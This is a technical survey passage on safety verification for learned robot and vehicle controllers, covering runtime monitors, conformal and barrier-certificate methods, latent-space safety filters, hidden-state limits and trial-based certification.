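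A model monitor would not have revealed this gap. The proved model allows the car ahead to brake but doesn't require it, so traffic that never brakes is consistent with the model. The controller monitor still protected the car when the traffic changed, because its proof had covered hard braking.

The researchers trained a smaller network with emergency braking in its training data. With this network, the car had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with the braking traffic, but a search again found thousands of situations that led to crashes. The proof guaranteed that braking would work, but when the car braked in these situations, 181 crashes remained in the default traffic and 40 in the braking traffic.

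This happened because the simulator approximates continuous motion with short time steps. For example, if a simulator moves a braking vehicle through each 0.1-second step at the speed it had when the step began, a vehicle that would really stop from 10 m/s in 10 m takes 10.5 m in the simulation. Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator in its existing form is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks.

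### When an ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Neural world models usually lack a proved list of possible outcomes, so researchers look for other signs that a prediction is unreliable. The most common sign is ensemble disagreement, which measures how much several networks' predictions differ. Many pessimistic offline methods use it as their penalty. As with CRABS, it can't detect an error that all the networks share.

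*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) tested this signal on the kind of world model used in Dreamer. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short vector, the latent state, and the model predicts how this vector will change. The four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move. The researchers trained five agents per task, each with an ensemble of five networks.

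One experiment started 50-step imagined trajectories from familiar and unfamiliar states, then compared the predicted body positions with those the simulator produced from the same actions. The error grew along the imagined trajectories in both cases. Disagreement stayed low throughout the trajectories from familiar states. From unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the predictions remained wrong.

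The imagined trajectories appear to drift towards situations that are common in the training data, where the networks agree. For instance, the model might predict that a stumbling robot regains its stride when the real one would fall. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, so it is weaker than the evidence that disagreement stops tracking error. The model also predicted too much reward along these trajectories, so a planner could favour them while disagreement among the networks stays low.

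Other experiments had better results. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured whether larger disagreement went with larger error, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.68 for actions typical of a trained policy but 0.03 for random actions. In two other families, it was 0.78 and 0.42 across a mixture of situations. Adding distance from the training data to the score helped in the first family but made the ordering slightly worse in the other two.

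*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement tracks error within the imagined trajectories of a released robot model, so the drift in *Biased Dreams* does not occur in every case. The correlation was at least 0.58 even among predictions the same number of steps ahead. But an alarm needs a threshold as well as a correct ranking of predictions by error, and a threshold that suits one model or task may not suit another.

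### Comparing predictions with observations

A more direct signal is the difference between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this difference to adjust a safety filter. The filter's learned value function estimates how safe the robot can remain from a given latent state if it acts as cautiously as possible. When the estimate falls below a threshold, a backup policy takes over.

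The filter searches a ball around the predicted next state for the latent state with the lowest safety estimate. The ball grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate, so the backup policy takes over earlier.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. Engineers choose a target α for the share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius. The algorithm keeps a working value α(t), sets the radius to the 1 − α(t) quantile of past errors, and updates after each step:

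α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast the working value adjusts. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each miss lowers the working value by 0.04, which enlarges the ball, and each step without a miss raises the value by 0.01. Four steps without a miss therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses near 20%.

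Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

which is 17/T with these settings. The bound holds for any sequence of errors, without exchangeability, because the working value can't drift far. If it reaches 0, the radius becomes infinite and misses stop. If it reaches 1, every step counts as a miss and the value falls again.

An infinite ball would be useless to a robot, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius using errors from earlier runs. This weakens the guarantee and brings back the exchangeability assumption. With the settings for their physical robot, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the capped radius on no more than 45% + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, that allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 56% of steps. The bound doesn't limit when these misses occur, so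 they could all come just before an accident.

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car. They trained its world model without any slippery ground, then added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Three other safety filters let it hit an obstacle. One of them relied on ensemble disagreement, which hardly changed inside the zone. Another compared the value function with a target computed from the same world model, so both could be wrong together. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered it away in time.

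They then ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The tests replayed recorded successes and failures with four filters under three conditions: normal operation, a sudden forceful throw, and camera images that arrived ten steps late. All four filters prevented many failures in normal operation. The new filter and the one based on disagreement also did well with forceful throws. With delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failed runs as the best of the other three.

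Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It bounds only the size of the prediction errors. The value function and backup policy are learned, and could be wrong even when every error is within the radius. Interventions can also break exchangeability if the earlier runs contained no similar recovery actions.

Prediction error can also rise for harmless reasons. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) changed the colours in simulated scenes without changing the physical state, and the error still increased. A robot could therefore become cautious because of new paint or lighting. But the error may stay small if the encoder leaves a hazard out of the latent state.

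### Checking the certificate while the agent acts

Engineers can also monitor a safety certificate instead of the model. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for barrier functions that are too large to verify over the whole state space. At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could soon enter, and verifies the barrier function's conditions only there. If each check finishes before the next observation and looks far enough ahead, a positive result guarantees that the conditions will hold for the chosen period.

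They tested it on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables. A conventional verifier had run for two hours on one barrier network without reaching an answer. The monitor found violations of the network's conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a 40-step lookahead, and in 164 with a 200-step lookahead. Across all the networks, each check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions.

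This monitor checks the policy claim piece by piece but doesn't test the model claim, because it still relies on the system's equations to predict where the satellite could go. For the vehicle approaching the wall, a monitor that used the model's value of b, 5 m/s², would accept braking at 11 m until the real brakes proved weaker.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, avoid the need for a model. Their barrier function B is at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each step by

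1 + λ × (change in B)

Here λ is the size of a bet, chosen before the step, that B will rise. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase the expected score, so the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the monitor checks it. To limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

The bet can be at most 1/B, which keeps the score from becoming negative. Suppose B starts at 0.02 and rises by 20% per step. The largest bet multiplies the score by 1.2 each time, so the alarm comes after 17 steps, when B is about 0.44. But if B starts at 0.1 and climbs steadily to 1 at the edge of the safe region, the score can't exceed 10, and the system leaves the region without an alarm. A valid certificate that starts at 0.1 permits a 10% chance of leaving, so a single exit isn't enough evidence for a 5% test.

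Engineers can lower the threshold early in a run to get faster alarms, but this also causes more false alarms. Cao and colleagues tested three settings on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a large pre-trained model that turns images and instructions into actions. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand, and stopped the arm when the monitor raised an alarm.

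| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| Higher early in the run | 10% | 65 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| Lower early in the run | 27% | 19 |

At the lowest threshold, no fault-free run raised an alarm. Stopping the arm kept it in the workspace but didn't repair the fault, and the arm completed only about 6% of the tasks with faults. An alarm doesn't always mean danger. In another test, added noise made the certificate invalid and triggered alarms in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region.

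### Alarms that come too late

A monitor prevents an accident only if it detects the problem early enough for the backup policy to reach safety. In one run of the robot arm, the alarm came at step 154, and without a stop the arm would have left the workspace at step 206. In other runs, the arm left after only 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. Wang and colleagues describe how a model that loses track of an obstacle can lead a planner to choose a blocked path, and the delay in carrying out a new command may then leave too little time to stop.

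Even instant detection can be too late. The vehicle whose policy brakes at 13.5 m has an error set with b ≥ 3.8 m/s², but on the wet road b is 3. The monitor gets no evidence about b until the vehicle brakes. In the first 0.1 seconds of braking, the speed falls by 0.3 m/s instead of at least 0.38, so a model monitor with accurate sensors can raise the alarm immediately. But the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can, and it still hits the wall at about 4.4 m/s. To prevent the collision, the evidence had to arrive at least 3.2 m, or about a third of a second, earlier.

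The vehicle could test its brakes 20 m from the wall, where it still has room to stop. That works if the whole road is wet, but not if the water starts 15 m from the wall, because the vehicle would then test its brakes on dry ground. Engineers could instead limit the approach speed to just under 9 m/s, so that braking 13.5 m from the wall is enough even with b = 3. The vehicle would then be safe before the monitor had any evidence, but only because the engineers had allowed for a wet road.

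## Certificates in the latent space of a world model

A robot that works from camera images usually predicts latent states, because planning and verification take much less computation with a short vector than with thousands of pixels. But a certificate computed in the latent space applies to latent states, and two different physical situations can have the same latent state. If one is safe and the other isn't, no rule that uses only the latent state can treat them differently.

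This gap is separate from model error. Suppose an encoder maps every image to the same vector. The next latent state is then perfectly predictable, so a model claim with ε = 0 is true, although the robot cannot tell one image from another. Losing only some of the information can be just as hard to notice. For the vehicle approaching the wall, an encoder that dropped the difference between wet and dry roads would cause no prediction errors until the vehicle braked, whereas one that dropped the speed would cause large errors, because the next distance depends on the speed.

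### Latent safety filters

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are easy to recognise in an image but very hard to describe with equations. For these, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a shield that works entirely on latent states:

1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions, including recordings of failures.
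2. They label images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones.
3. Using reinforcement learning inside the world model, they train a safety policy and a value function V that approximately satisfies V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }. Here z′ is the predicted next latent state, and the maximum is over all actions.
4. While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state that each proposed action would lead to. If V is above a small threshold there, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the safety policy acts.

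V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose ℓ were the vehicle's distance from the wall, and the model's brakes needed 10 m to stop it from 10 m/s. At that speed, V would be 1 m when the wall is 11 m away and −1 m when it is 9 m away. A negative V means failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed run, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, after they had fallen.

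The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car for which they could compute the exact answer. In 250 runs, each from a starting state where safety was possible, the filter kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for the same method with access to the true state. In the block task, it cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. On a real robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles, a badly trained policy spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it.

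The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags much like the Skittles bags, while the transition model had no data on how stiffer bags move, which would make the failure an ordinary model error.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and V may all be wrong. Even an exact solution for V would only assure safety relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

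### A failure that leaves no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system whose latent model is perfect and for which no certificate exists. The state has two variables, x and y, and the encoder keeps only x:

dx/dt = u

dy/dt = bx − ay

The policy chooses the action u from x alone. The system is safe while h = 1 − x − wy is at least zero, where w sets how much y matters. For example, x could be a cart's position, which a camera shows, and y the excess heat in its battery, which the camera doesn't show. The heat tends to die out if a is positive and causes further heating if a is negative.

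Because y never affects x, the latent model dx/dt = u is exactly right. Suppose the cart stands still at x = 0 with u = 0, w = 1 and a = −0.5. If y starts at 0.01, then h = 1 − 0.01e^(0.5t).

| Time | Latent state x | Hidden variable y | True safety h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.48 | −0.48 |
| 15 | 0 | 18.1 | −17.1 |

The system becomes unsafe at about t = 9.2. If y had started at exactly 0, it would have stayed there and h would have been 1 forever.

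Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function φ of the latent state that never exceeds the true safety h in any state the system can reach. The latent state is 0 throughout the failing run, so φ(0) would have to be at or below every value of h in that run. This is impossible because h falls without limit. An engineer who looked only at the latent model might choose φ = 1 − x, which passes the usual barrier check in that model but equals 1 throughout the failing run.

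A monitor that receives only latent states and actions doesn't help either, because these are the same at every moment in the failing run and the safe run. It must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. The proof covers monitors with unlimited memory. It also covers monitors that compare predicted and observed latent states, as Cao and Bansal's filter does, and here the prediction error is exactly zero.

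The impossibility depends on three conditions: the latent state carries no information about the hidden variable, the hidden variable grows, and h falls without limit as it grows. If the heat slowed the cart slightly, so that dx/dt = u − 0.01y, a monitor could work out y from the cart's motion, although doing so would multiply any measurement noise by 100. If the harm levelled off, for example with h = 1 − x − 0.5 tanh(y), then φ = 0.5 − x would be a valid certificate, because tanh never exceeds 1. Real quantities such as temperature have limits, but if a battery catches fire well below the highest temperature it can reach, a certificate that allows for the hottest possible battery would classify every latent state as unsafe.

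Another, more familiar example in the paper is a pole balanced on a cart with a 4-metre track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but drops the cart's position and speed. The model loses no accuracy, because the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is. In two simulated runs with identical latent states, the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

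### A margin for the model and a margin for look-alikes

If the hidden part of the state stays within limits, a certificate in the latent space can still guarantee something about the world. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out the allowance for model error. Their barrier function φ is positive in the certified region (the opposite sign from B in earlier sections), and in the latent model it must satisfy

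dφ/dt ≥ −rφ

for some positive rate r. The value of φ may fall quickly while it is large, but it can't cross zero.

Suppose the latent state's true rate of change differs from the model's by at most ε, and φ has Lipschitz constant L. In the world, φ can then fall below zero, but if it starts above −Lε/r, it never falls below that value. When φ equals −Lε/r, the condition makes it rise at a rate of at least Lε in the model, and the model's error can lower that rate by at most Lε, so φ does not decrease. With L = 1, ε = 0.02 and r = 0.2, φ never falls below −0.1, however long the run lasts.

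To turn this into a safety guarantee, Lutkus and colleagues require that no unsafe physical state map to a latent state with φ ≥ −Lε/r. In the two-variable system, every latent state corresponds to at least one unsafe physical state, so the requirement can't be met and their theorem doesn't apply. Even where the requirement can be met, it excludes every safe state that shares a latent state with an unsafe one.

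Mootz and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing requirement with a second margin. For each latent state, they pick one reference state among the physical states that share it. D is the largest amount by which h in any reachable look-alike falls below h in the reference state. If φ never exceeds h in the reference states, and the run starts with φ ≥ −Lε/r, then at all times

h ≥ −(Lε/r + D)

This limit is negative, so it doesn't yet prove safety. The engineer has to subtract both margins from φ and check that the new, smaller region still satisfies the barrier condition.

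Suppose the cart in the two-variable system stands at x = 0.5, with b = 1, w = 0.5 and y starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier φ = 1 − x is 0.5 throughout, and the model is exact, so only D matters.

| How fast y dies out (a) | Upper limit on y | D | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | infinite | no limit |

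For linear systems, an engineer can test from the equations alone whether D is finite, before training a policy. Roughly, h must not depend on any hidden motion that grows. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that every hidden motion either grows or dies out.

Learned encoders rarely come with such equations, so the researchers estimated the margins from data. They trained 60 small neural networks to compress the cart-pole's four variables into two. For half of them, the training also required that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. This requirement reduced the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. The improvement did not show up in the model error, which was slightly higher on average with the requirement (1.29) than without it (0.96).

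The estimated margins left room for a certified region in 29 of 30 cases with the requirement. Without it, they left no room in any of the 29 cases where the policy kept the cart on the track. The policies behaved well in 59 of the 60 cases, so the encoders differed in what an engineer could hope to certify, not in how the cart moved. The estimates came from samples, so they didn't certify anything. The encoders received the true state instead of images, and the theory doesn't yet cover encoders with memory, such as those in Dreamer.

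### What a camera cannot show

An encoder can't keep information that its sensors never supplied. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated two forms of this problem on a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the observation doesn't reveal whether the robot is violating the specification now. In a prediction gap, the observation reveals a failure once it happens but gives too little warning of it.

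One experiment created an estimation gap by having the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The latent safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. With a world model trained on colour images, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. When the model was also trained on infrared images, the filter lifted the pan every time.

Accuracy scores understated the problem. A simple classifier could tell whether the wax was too hot with 87% accuracy from the encoded colour images and 97% from the infrared ones. But the wax was usually not too hot, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would also have scored well. The researchers therefore used mutual information to estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each kind of image removes. The estimates were 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

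They then trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using the colour camera alone. The encoded colour images still contained little information about the temperature (15% by the same measure), and the filter lifted the pan earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. The training may have taught the model that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it didn't enable the filter to detect when lifting was necessary.

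In the prediction gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed a spill clearly once it happened, but beforehand the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at less than 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues addressed this with conformal prediction. They used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold for each model so that the robot would block all but about 12% of the pours that lead to a spill. The robot blocked any pour with a predicted spill probability of at least 2% when it used the camera-only model, and at least 24% when it used the model with touch. With either model, it then spilled rice in 14% of new trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless,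 it completed the motion in 60% of trials with touch but only 18% with the camera alone.

### The cost in refused actions

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions an encoder forces a filter to refuse. The paper calls an action a hazard if it leads to a violation even when the backup policy takes over afterwards. It groups recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

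Suppose a dataset has 100 safe actions and 10 hazards in three cells. The first cell has 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second has 30 safe actions and one hazard, and the third has 20 safe actions and nine hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to avoid accepting any recorded hazard, so it also refuses the 50 safe actions in them. The overlap is therefore 50%, and the researchers prove that the overlap is always the lowest possible refusal rate for safe actions under such a filter.

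They tested three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block stands at a random place in each episode. It is visible in the camera images, but the ball's measured position and speed reveal nothing about it. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The planner was the same in every test, and only the filter's latent state differed:

- The planner's own latent state comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
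- The jointly trained latent state comes from a world model that also learned to predict the labels.
- The safety encoder is a separate network that learned only from the labels.

The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on each latent state. To calibrate it to accept at most 2% of hazards, they took one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score.

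| | Planner's own latent state | Jointly trained | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block, accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall / the block | 1% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 6% / 1% |

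All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the one that used the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. It could still come close because the target is an average and the walls cause most of the hazards.

To check whether the encoders had discarded the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, because the planner's encoder had discarded the block, though the images showed it. With the separate safety encoder, the filter was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

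Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate safety encoder therefore prevented most contacts without lowering the share of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other two encoders, but their filters stopped the ball short of the goal in more than 60% of the episodes where a goal was reachable, which also kept it from hitting walls.

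These results come from one maze and one kind of world model. The 2% bound applies to hazards like those in the recorded data, where the actions were random, and a planner's actions may be different. The overlap depends on the size of the cells, so encoders can be compared only on the same grid. With twice as many latent cells, the overlap falls to about 85% for the planner's latent state and 37% for the safety encoder. Missing information does not explain every refusal. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when it received the true state, including the block's position, which is more than it refused with the safety encoder.

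### A combined claim from camera images

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath and colleagues come closest to a combined claim for a robot that sees only images. Their planner looks for a plan that stays safe under every prediction error within a calibrated bound. It combines four components:

- **A small latent state.** In the tasks with safety constraints, the encoder compresses each image into 5 or 12 numbers. The model also receives the change in these numbers since the previous image, which serves as a kind of velocity.
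- **Calibrated error sets.** Around each predicted latent state, conformal prediction gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true one with a chosen probability.
- **A calibrated constraint classifier.** The researchers train a classifier on images labelled as violating the constraint or not. They then use held-out images of violations to set a threshold that only a chosen share of new violations should pass.
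- **Reachable tubes.** The planner computes the reachable set for each step of a plan, allowing for any error in the ellipsoids. The whole tube has to pass the classifier's threshold and stay in a region typical of the calibration data.

The planner chooses corrections along with the plan, so the robot steers back to the plan when it drifts. This limits compounding error and keeps the tubes narrow enough to be useful.

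The theorem states that the robot's latent state stays in the tubes for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the method divides δ equally among the steps, the probability that at least one ellipsoid fails to contain the true latent state is at most δ. If they all contain it, the tubes contain the run by construction.

The researchers tested the planner in simulation on three tasks, with 35 random starts and goals for each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid certain joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. The table gives the share of runs that met the constraint.

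| Task | Full method | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The full method was both safe and successful in 100%, 94% and 89% of runs. The planner without tubes used the same classifier and also had to stay near the calibration data, which suggests that the allowance for model error accounted for most of the difference on the cube and rope tasks. The result for the latent safety filter is weaker evidence, because the researchers trained their own version for these tasks. They also used real robot arms to move a rope, but only to test planning without safety constraints.

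The guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. The calibration of the error sets allowed a failure rate of 10% for the arm and the cube and 40% for the rope, so the theorem guarantees at best a 60% chance that the rope stays in its tubes. The guarantee covers a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, while the robot replans at every step until the task is finished. The tubes also come from a linear approximation of the learned model around the plan, and the error sets don't include the error of that approximation.

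The theorem's main assumption is that prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, which is doubtful for a planner that chooses its own actions. The calibration data also came from the same expert runs used to train the models. Models often make smaller errors on their training data than on new data, which would make the ellipsoids too small.

The theorem covers only the tubes, so the constraint classifier needs its own guarantee. Its calibration data were images of sampled configurations, not situations the planner had selected, so this guarantee also depends on exchangeability. An engineer would have to add the classifier's failure probability to that of the tubes.

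The classifier's labels are also the only part of the method that could expose a hidden variable like the battery's heat. The prediction errors would be zero, so the tubes would be narrow and give no sign of the problem. But images labelled as violations would have the same latent states as safe ones, so calibration would set a threshold strict enough to reject both. The robot would do very little, but the engineer would learn that the encoder was inadequate. This works only if whoever labels the images knows the true state, which in these tests came from the simulator.

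## Certifying a policy from trials, real and simulated

An engineer can avoid making any claim about the model by running the policy in the world and counting its failures. Real trials include whatever a model or an encoder leaves out. If the cart's hidden battery heat starts a fire, the trial counts as a failure even if the latent state never changed.

### How many trials

If a policy fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through N trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 1% and N = 299, that is just under 5%. An engineer who sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. For a limit ε and an error probability β, the number of failure-free trials needed is

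N ≥ log β / log(1 − ε)

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below ε takes about 3/ε trials without a failure, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 473.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, 299 trials would take about 12 hours and 3 million would take 120,000 hours.

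The bound applies to one policy under the conditions the engineer sampled for the trials. Like a conformal bound, it limits the average failure rate over those conditions, so a policy can meet it and still fail every time in a rare condition. Suppose 0.5% of trips are on wet roads, and the policy crashes on all of those trips and no others. Its failure rate is 0.5%, within the limit, and there is a 22% chance that 299 random trips include no wet roads. If wet roads later make up 30% of trips, the failure rate rises to 30%. The limit is also per trip, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of trips.

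The bound does not apply to a retrained policy, which may fail in situations that the old one handled. Testing more versions also raises the chance that one passes by luck. A policy with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 299 trials, so if engineers test 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Engineers can keep the overall error probability at 5% by dividing it among the 20 tests, which raises the requirement to 597 trials per version.

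### Certificates from sampled runs

A count of failures doesn't show how close the successful runs came to danger. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) learn a barrier function without a model of the dynamics. They draw starting states independently at random, record the run from each, and train a neural network V on these runs to act as the barrier function. As before, the sign of V must separate the starting states from the unsafe ones, but V may rise during a run of T steps, provided each step raises it by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the starting states and its lowest value on the unsafe ones.

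For example, if the highest starting value is −1, the lowest unsafe value is 1 and a run lasts 100 steps, V must rise by less than 0.02 per step so that it can't reach 1 before the run ends.

The researchers can check this limit on V's rise only on the recorded runs, so the guarantee for a new run is probabilistic. Its strength depends on how many of the runs determined V. If training on 20 of 1,000 runs would have produced the same V, the other 980 serve much like tests that V has passed. The training algorithm keeps track of a subset that is enough to produce V, and a smaller subset gives a stronger guarantee.

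The table compares this bound with the one from simply counting failures. Both use 1,000 runs and 99.999% confidence.

| Simulated system | Limit on risk from the certificate | Limit on risk from counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, always safe | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Two variables, about 1.3% of runs unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% |

Counting gives a better bound than the certificate in every case. On the first system, it takes six seconds, compared with about two hours for the certificate. However, the certificate also provides a function that gives every state a value, which the researchers hope to use for designing controllers.

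An earlier method guarantees safety from every starting state, but it needs Lipschitz constants and far more data. For a motor with two state variables, it needed 257,149 samples to reach 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues could bound the risk at 1% with the same confidence using 1,000 runs. On a system with four variables, the earlier method reached practically no confidence even with 10¹⁹ samples.

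A system that moves continuously could enter and leave an unsafe region between two recorded states. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) therefore tightens the limit on V's rise by a margin proportional to the longest time between measurements, so recording twice as often halves the margin. The margin also depends on how fast the system can move and how sharply its dynamics can change, so the method again needs a regularity assumption.

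*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one short run because it assumes much more. It assumes that the measurements contain no noise and that the next state is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, such as x, sin²x and e^(−x), with only the weights unknown. In the main example, which has two state variables and six terms, a run of seven samples is enough to reconstruct the dynamics. The solver dReal can then check a barrier function over the whole region.

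Their barrier function B may also rise temporarily. In the example, B may rise by up to 0.1 in one step, as long as after two steps it is no higher than where it started, and every unsafe state must have a value above 0.1. The function they found fails the usual conditions, which don't allow B to rise at all.

This method still depends on a claim about the model, because the solver checks the reconstructed equations rather than the vehicle itself. If an engineer knew that the vehicle's deceleration was a constant plus a multiple of its speed, two exact measurements at different speeds would determine the deceleration at every speed. But if the real brakes had the hidden dip between 7 and 8 m/s, the list of terms would not include one for the dip, and the solver could approve a policy that crashes.

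### Policies tested in generated video

Real trials are slow, so researchers also test robot policies inside generative video models. They usually check the results against reality by calculating the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the plotted points lie exactly on a rising line. The correlation can be high even when the predictions are inaccurate. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in reality and 10%, 20% and 30% in the simulator, the correlation is 1. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that such simulators are useful for ranking policies even when the simulated success rates don't match the real ones.

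Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* compares eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The researchers fine-tuned the Veo 2 video model on robot recordings and tested the policies on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They checked the predictions from all their experiments against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

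The researchers then edited the starting images and rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that adding toys to the table would affect its success rate least, a coloured cloth would affect it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would affect it most. Across these changes, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.86, though the simulated rates were again lower than the real ones. The simulator reproduced contact between the robot and small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge whether it succeeded.

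The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. Both failures recurred when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props. A simulator can help find failures even if its success rates are wrong, because a real trial can confirm each suspected failure. But finding no failures in the simulator doesn't show that the policy is safe.

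Other simulators are too optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks and found that the policies did better in its world models than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed failed grasps as successes. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey, points out that such errors make a policy look better than it is. They are especially likely if the policy was trained in the same simulator, because of model exploitation.

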